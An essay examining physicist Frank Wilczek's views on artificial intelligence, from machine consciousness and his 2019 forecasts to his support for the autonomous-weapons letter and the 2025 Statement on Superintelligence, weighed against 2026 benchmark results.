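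Someone in the audience distinguished between people using AI for their own purposes and AI developing purposes of its own. Wilczek thought the second was still relatively far off. For now, he was more worried about systems that gradually remove people from decisions, and he called human control the safety net. This worry is narrower than the joint article's long-term question of whether anyone could control AI at all.

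He was still enthusiastic about the machines themselves. For Brown University's 250th anniversary he was asked to predict the next 250 years of physics. He decided that no one could do that, and predicted the next 100 instead. His essay, *Physics in 100 Years*, is dated March 2015. In the version for American public television's website, *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, he predicts "self-assembling, self-reproducing, and autonomously creative machines". They would build other machines from raw materials with very little human supervision, and could eventually turn whole deserts into computers.

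In July 2015 he supported a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, presented on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, calls for the ban. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones don't count, because people choose their targets. The letter grants that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers' lives, but warns that this would also make it easier to go to war.

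Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* names Wilczek among the prominent supporters, along with Hawking, Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky. More than a thousand people had signed by then, and the total later passed 34,000. FLI lists AI and robotics researchers separately from "other endorsers", and Wilczek is presumably among the other endorsers.

Wilczek had warned about machines whose own motives go wrong, while the letter is mostly about weapons that work exactly as their owners intend. The letter argues that because these weapons need no rare materials, they will become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and terrorists and dictators will get them. A ban could help with both dangers. The openness Wilczek recommended at Arizona State is harder to reconcile with the letter, because terrorists and dictators could also read published research on such weapons.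 Engineers can usually repair a computer security flaw once someone has published it, but it is less clear what the equivalent repair would be for a cheap weapon that anyone can copy.

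## What has he argued about machine minds, and how have his views held up?

Wilczek made his fullest case about machine minds in 2019, in a chapter for *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays on AI edited by Edge's founder, John Brockman. The chapter develops his 2015 remark that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they come about.

### The unity of intelligence

Wilczek, in *The Unity of Intelligence*, starts from three questions that people debate without ever agreeing. Can an AI be conscious? Can it be creative? Can it be evil? He thinks it would be very surprising if the answer to any of them were no. His argument has two premises and two conclusions:

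1. The human mind emerges from matter.
2. Matter is what physics says it is.
3. So the mind comes from physical processes that people understand and can reproduce by artificial means.
4. So natural intelligence is a special case of artificial intelligence.

The first premise is what Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, called the "astonishing hypothesis". In its support, Wilczek points out that neuroscientists treat the brain as a purely physical system and have never needed to add anything else in thousands of experiments. He also notes that physicists shield delicate experiments from stray magnetic fields, tiny earthquakes and passing cars, but have never had to allow for what the people nearby are thinking. If thoughts could move matter by some unknown route, the instruments would probably have detected this by now.

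Wilczek grants in the chapter that both premises are hypotheses. But he argues that they could fail only if a large, unknown physical effect occurred at the ordinary temperatures and pressures inside a skull and had escaped decades of determined searching. He told Big Think, an online video and essay site, that the physical basis of mind is a "working hypothesis", and that scientists are very far from explaining the brain in physical terms.

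Most scientists would accept the premises. The third step is less secure, because people can know the laws that particles in a brain obey without being able to build a brain. In Wilczek's own field, physicists have had the equations of QCD since 1973, but an enormous computer still needs months to work out what one proton does in an instant. The argument supports the possibility of machines that can do whatever people do, but it would have been about as strong in 1950, so it can't be used to predict when they will be built.

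The fourth step sounds odd because nobody built the human brain. Wilczek presumably means that minds like ours are among the many kinds that engineers could build in principle.

### Is reproducing the function enough?

The argument needs little more to show that a machine could be creative or evil. If a machine regularly did what creative people do, there would be little reason to deny that it was creative. Consciousness is harder to establish, because a machine could conceivably do everything a person does and experience nothing.

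Wilczek treats duplicating a brain's physical processes as equivalent to simulating them accurately. A duplicate would be a second brain, and if matter gives rise to the first mind, it should give rise to the second. A simulation, however, is a computer working through a description of a brain, and it may not produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Conscious Entities (2014), a blog about the philosophy of mind, raises this worry about a very similar argument, which explicitly assumes that a computer can simulate any physical process to any precision. To get from an accurate simulation to a conscious machine, Wilczek also needs the premise that reproducing what a brain does is enough to reproduce what it feels like to have one.

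That premise may be true. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, and consciousness could be more like arithmetic than like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. But the evidence about magnetic fields and passing cars doesn't help settle which it is.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), denies that computation is a sufficient basis for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He can accept both of Wilczek's premises, because a living body is as physical as a computer, and disputes only which physical facts matter for consciousness.

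One possible reply is that life is itself a kind of computation. The Google researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika had argued this in the magazine *Noema*, which later set their essay against Seth's view in *Only what is alive can be conscious*. They think organic and inorganic intelligence follow the same rules as they grow, heal and reproduce. If so, requiring life for consciousness wouldn't rule machines out, although the two don't claim that AI can become conscious. The reply weakens Seth's position but doesn't settle the matter, because a program can follow the rules by which a cell repairs itself without repairing any cell. The rainstorm problem therefore applies to simulating life as well.

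Wilczek has shown little interest in this dispute. When the novelist Ian McEwan asked him in 2019 about the chances of a self-conscious machine, he answered that most physicists consider consciousness an epiphenomenon, and that he didn't think of it as a central problem. An epiphenomenon is caused by physical events but has no effects of its own. This answer is hard to reconcile with his confident "yes" in the chapter, because if consciousness has no effects, no experiment on a machine's behaviour could reveal whether it is there.

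### How machines and brains compare

McEwan's question followed a talk that Wilczek gave at a conference on the book's themes in Morris, Connecticut. In the talk, which Edge published in July 2019 as *Ecology of Intelligence*, Wilczek (2019) asked why machines weren't already doing better, given their many advantages. They are fast, and because they work digitally they can correct errors and copy huge amounts of information exactly. They are also modular, so a machine that needs to see ultraviolet light can have an ultraviolet camera plugged in. They don't need sleep, and they don't die.

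Wilczek's figure for how much faster machines are than people is wrong. He said that transistors perform 10 billion operations a second, while people stop noticing the separate pictures in a film at about 40 a second. He called this a factor of at least a billion, "plus an order of magnitude". But 10 billion divided by 40 is 250 million. In the chapter he writes "close to a billion", which is still about four times the correct figure.

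A factor of 250 million is also enormous, so the slip hardly affects his point. A bigger problem is that he compares the speed of a machine's smallest parts with the speed of a whole act of perception. Noticing a picture takes many neurons working together, and a computer also needs many transistor operations to recognise what is in one. The ratio is therefore a rather poor measure of how fast a person or a computer thinks.

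Speed also limits the size of a coherent mind, as he had explained in a *Wall Street Journal* column of February 2018, "Intelligent life elsewhere? Maybe it's hiding". The writer Nicholas Carr summarises the column in *AI*, a post on his blog Rough Type. A computer running at 10 gigahertz takes 10 billion steps a second, and light travels only about 3 centimetres during each one. No signal travels faster than light, so parts of the machine that are farther apart than this can't exchange signals within a single step.

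Wilczek suggested that astronomers may not have found alien civilisations because very advanced ones grow inward, where thinking is fast, and lose patience with the long delays of communicating across space. He thought such a civilisation "might just want to be left alone".

The physics is sound, but the limit applies only to a mind whose parts must all stay in sync at every step. Today's large AI systems run on thousands of chips spread across large buildings. Light takes a millionth of a second to cross 300 metres, which is long enough for 10,000 steps at 10 gigahertz, so the chips do a lot of work separately before they exchange results. The idea also explains the silence only if it holds for practically every civilisation, because a single one that preferred to spread out might be visible. Wilczek said in the 2019 talk that machines or cyborgs would lead the exploration of space, since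 human bodies are too delicate for it. Both ideas could be right if probes travel while the serious thinking is done at home.

### "Decades, if not centuries"

Brains have their own advantages. They repair themselves, and they use all three dimensions, while chips are nearly flat. They also work with eyes, ears and muscles that evolution has fitted closely to the world. Wilczek thought engineers could see how to match all of these advantages fairly soon.

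He saw no such path for the way brains grow and connect. A brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, which arise by repeated division from earlier cells, and engineering has no comparable way to multiply sophisticated parts. Each nerve cell has thousands of connections, compared with perhaps a hundred for a unit on a chip. A child starts with far more connections than it will keep, and experience strengthens some and removes others. Wilczek considered this learning from the world the main thing AI lacked. He said it looks slow but takes in so much information that it is worthwhile.

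He concluded that no singularity was imminent, because "the engineering substrate just isn't there". He told the audience not to expect quantum computers to bring one about either. He said AI would "fortunately" take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake human intelligence.

The art historian Caroline Jones asked whether a machine would need skin or breath if minds form through a body's contact with its surroundings. She suspected that the "meat" mattered more than physicists assume. Wilczek replied that some way of sensing the world was important. A skin might be useful, he said, but it could be plastic, and the number of eyes could vary. He made an exception for machines meant to live closely with people or to understand what people experience, which might need to resemble us quite accurately. The exception is a large one, because he expected people and machines to live together very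 closely.

When the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that self-driving cars were ten times better than human drivers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called the figure "way off base", since the cars had been driving in much easier conditions than people do. Wilczek sided with Brooks and treated the exchange as an example of why practical experience matters. Brooks also said he had never persuaded anyone to build a three-armed robot, however useful the third arm, because people found it too icky. He expected household robots to use changes in a Wi-Fi signal to sense things people can't, such as someone's breathing, and he wondered whether we would keep being surprised by what they could detect about us.

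In the most hopeful part of the talk, Wilczek said he expected a long period in which ordinary people, people enhanced by technology, independent machines and networks would coexist in what he called an ecology of intelligence. He thought it "very misguided" to think anyone could program morality into a machine. He believed that people learn morality by dealing with one another, without really knowing how, and that machines would have to learn it the same way. He thought several decades would be enough for this, because human institutions can change a good deal in that time.

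The hope is reasonable, but contact doesn't reliably produce good morals even among people, and Wilczek didn't explain why it should work better with machines. The hope also depends on the forecast, because a fast crossover may not leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

Wilczek didn't seem to mind that humans might eventually be overtaken. According to bobmorris.biz's *Frank Wilczek on the unity of intelligence*, the chapter ends with a line from a 1935 novel by Olaf Stapledon, in which the superhuman hero fondly calls our species "the Archaeopteryx of the spirit". Wilczek saw Archaeopteryx, an early feathered relative of modern birds, as a noble creature and a bridge to greater ones.

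### From the 2024 columns to the Statement

Wilczek wrote two pieces on AI for the *South China Morning Post*, "From physics to mind: where AI really came from" and "A Beautiful, Artificial Mind", which his list of his columns dates to 30 and 31 October 2024. The occasion was probably the Nobel Prize in Physics, which John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won three weeks earlier for work on neural networks. Hopfield's best-known network works as a memory, as does the one in Wilczek's 1991 patent.

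A year later Wilczek signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Wilczek among the Nobel laureates who signed but includes no explanation from him. (FLI's website now dates the announcement to March 2026.) Stuart Russell, who had written the 2014 warning with him, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

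The Statement's conditions are vague, because it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support counts as strong. In a poll published by FLI, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which suggests that the condition on public support was far from being met.

The Statement also differs from the 2019 talk on timing and method. According to FLI's announcement, leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Wilczek may have shortened his own estimate by then, or he may have thought the prohibition sensible whatever the date. In 2019 he wanted people and machines to learn by doing, while the Statement calls for agreement on safety before anyone builds superintelligence. These positions are compatible if the learning happens with weaker systems first.

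He clearly welcomed the AI he already had. CERN's *A word from the EP Department Head* (2025) places his interview with Charitos in the newsletter's December 2025 issue, published within about two months of the Statement. He told Charitos that he made a point of working with ChatGPT every day. He said it made writing much less lonely, helped him move between disciplines and made him feel smarter. He acknowledged that people could abuse AI but called it "a very positive development" overall. This is consistent with his signing the Statement, since ChatGPT as he knew it was not superintelligence, and FLI's announcement favours AI tools that people can control.

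He also told Charitos that current systems lacked curiosity, and that ChatGPT neither noticed its own mistakes nor surprised him with questions. He didn't think these limits were inherent. The milestone he was waiting for was an AI that invents a game like chess rather than one that plays it. He expected machines to eventually become curious and to some degree self-aware, and he hoped they would use beauty as a guide to truth if people taught them to.

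### His forecast and his complaints in late 2026

The most direct test of these views comes from Wilczek's own subject. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave AI models 50 well-defined, unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

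AI models still fall short on whole jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Measured against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

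On a strict reading, Wilczek's 2019 forecast has not failed yet, because he was talking about AI overtaking human intelligence in general, but only seven years have passed. It now looks unlikely that this will take several more decades, and very unlikely that it will take centuries.

His reason for the forecast has held up worse than the forecast. He thought machines lacked the necessary hardware, especially connections. But his figure of a hundred connections describes the physical wiring of a chip, whereas in a neural network that runs as software, a connection is a number in memory. One unit in a large language model commonly takes in thousands of values, about as many as he credited to a nerve cell. Developers therefore got around the limit using ordinary flat chips, without parts that grow or reproduce. They also did not wait for machines to explore the world. The models learned mainly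 from text, in which people had already recorded much of what they had found out, and then by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Unlike chips, brains still repair themselves and grow their own parts. Expert calculation in physics has turned out not to require these advantages.

His comments to Charitos about ChatGPT have held up better, with one exception. His claim that such a system won't notice its own mistakes was already too sweeping in 2025, because models trained to reason at length often went back and corrected a step. Still, Epoch found that models doing research relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, which is close to Wilczek's complaint. They also reused existing ideas. *TheoPhysEval* can't show whether models are curious, because it gave them the problems to solve.

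The faster pace is the biggest problem for his hope about morality. He was counting on people and machines of roughly comparable ability having decades to get used to each other. If the crossover comes much sooner, most of that adjustment will have to happen within a few years, while the machines keep changing, unless something like the prohibition he signed slows their development.
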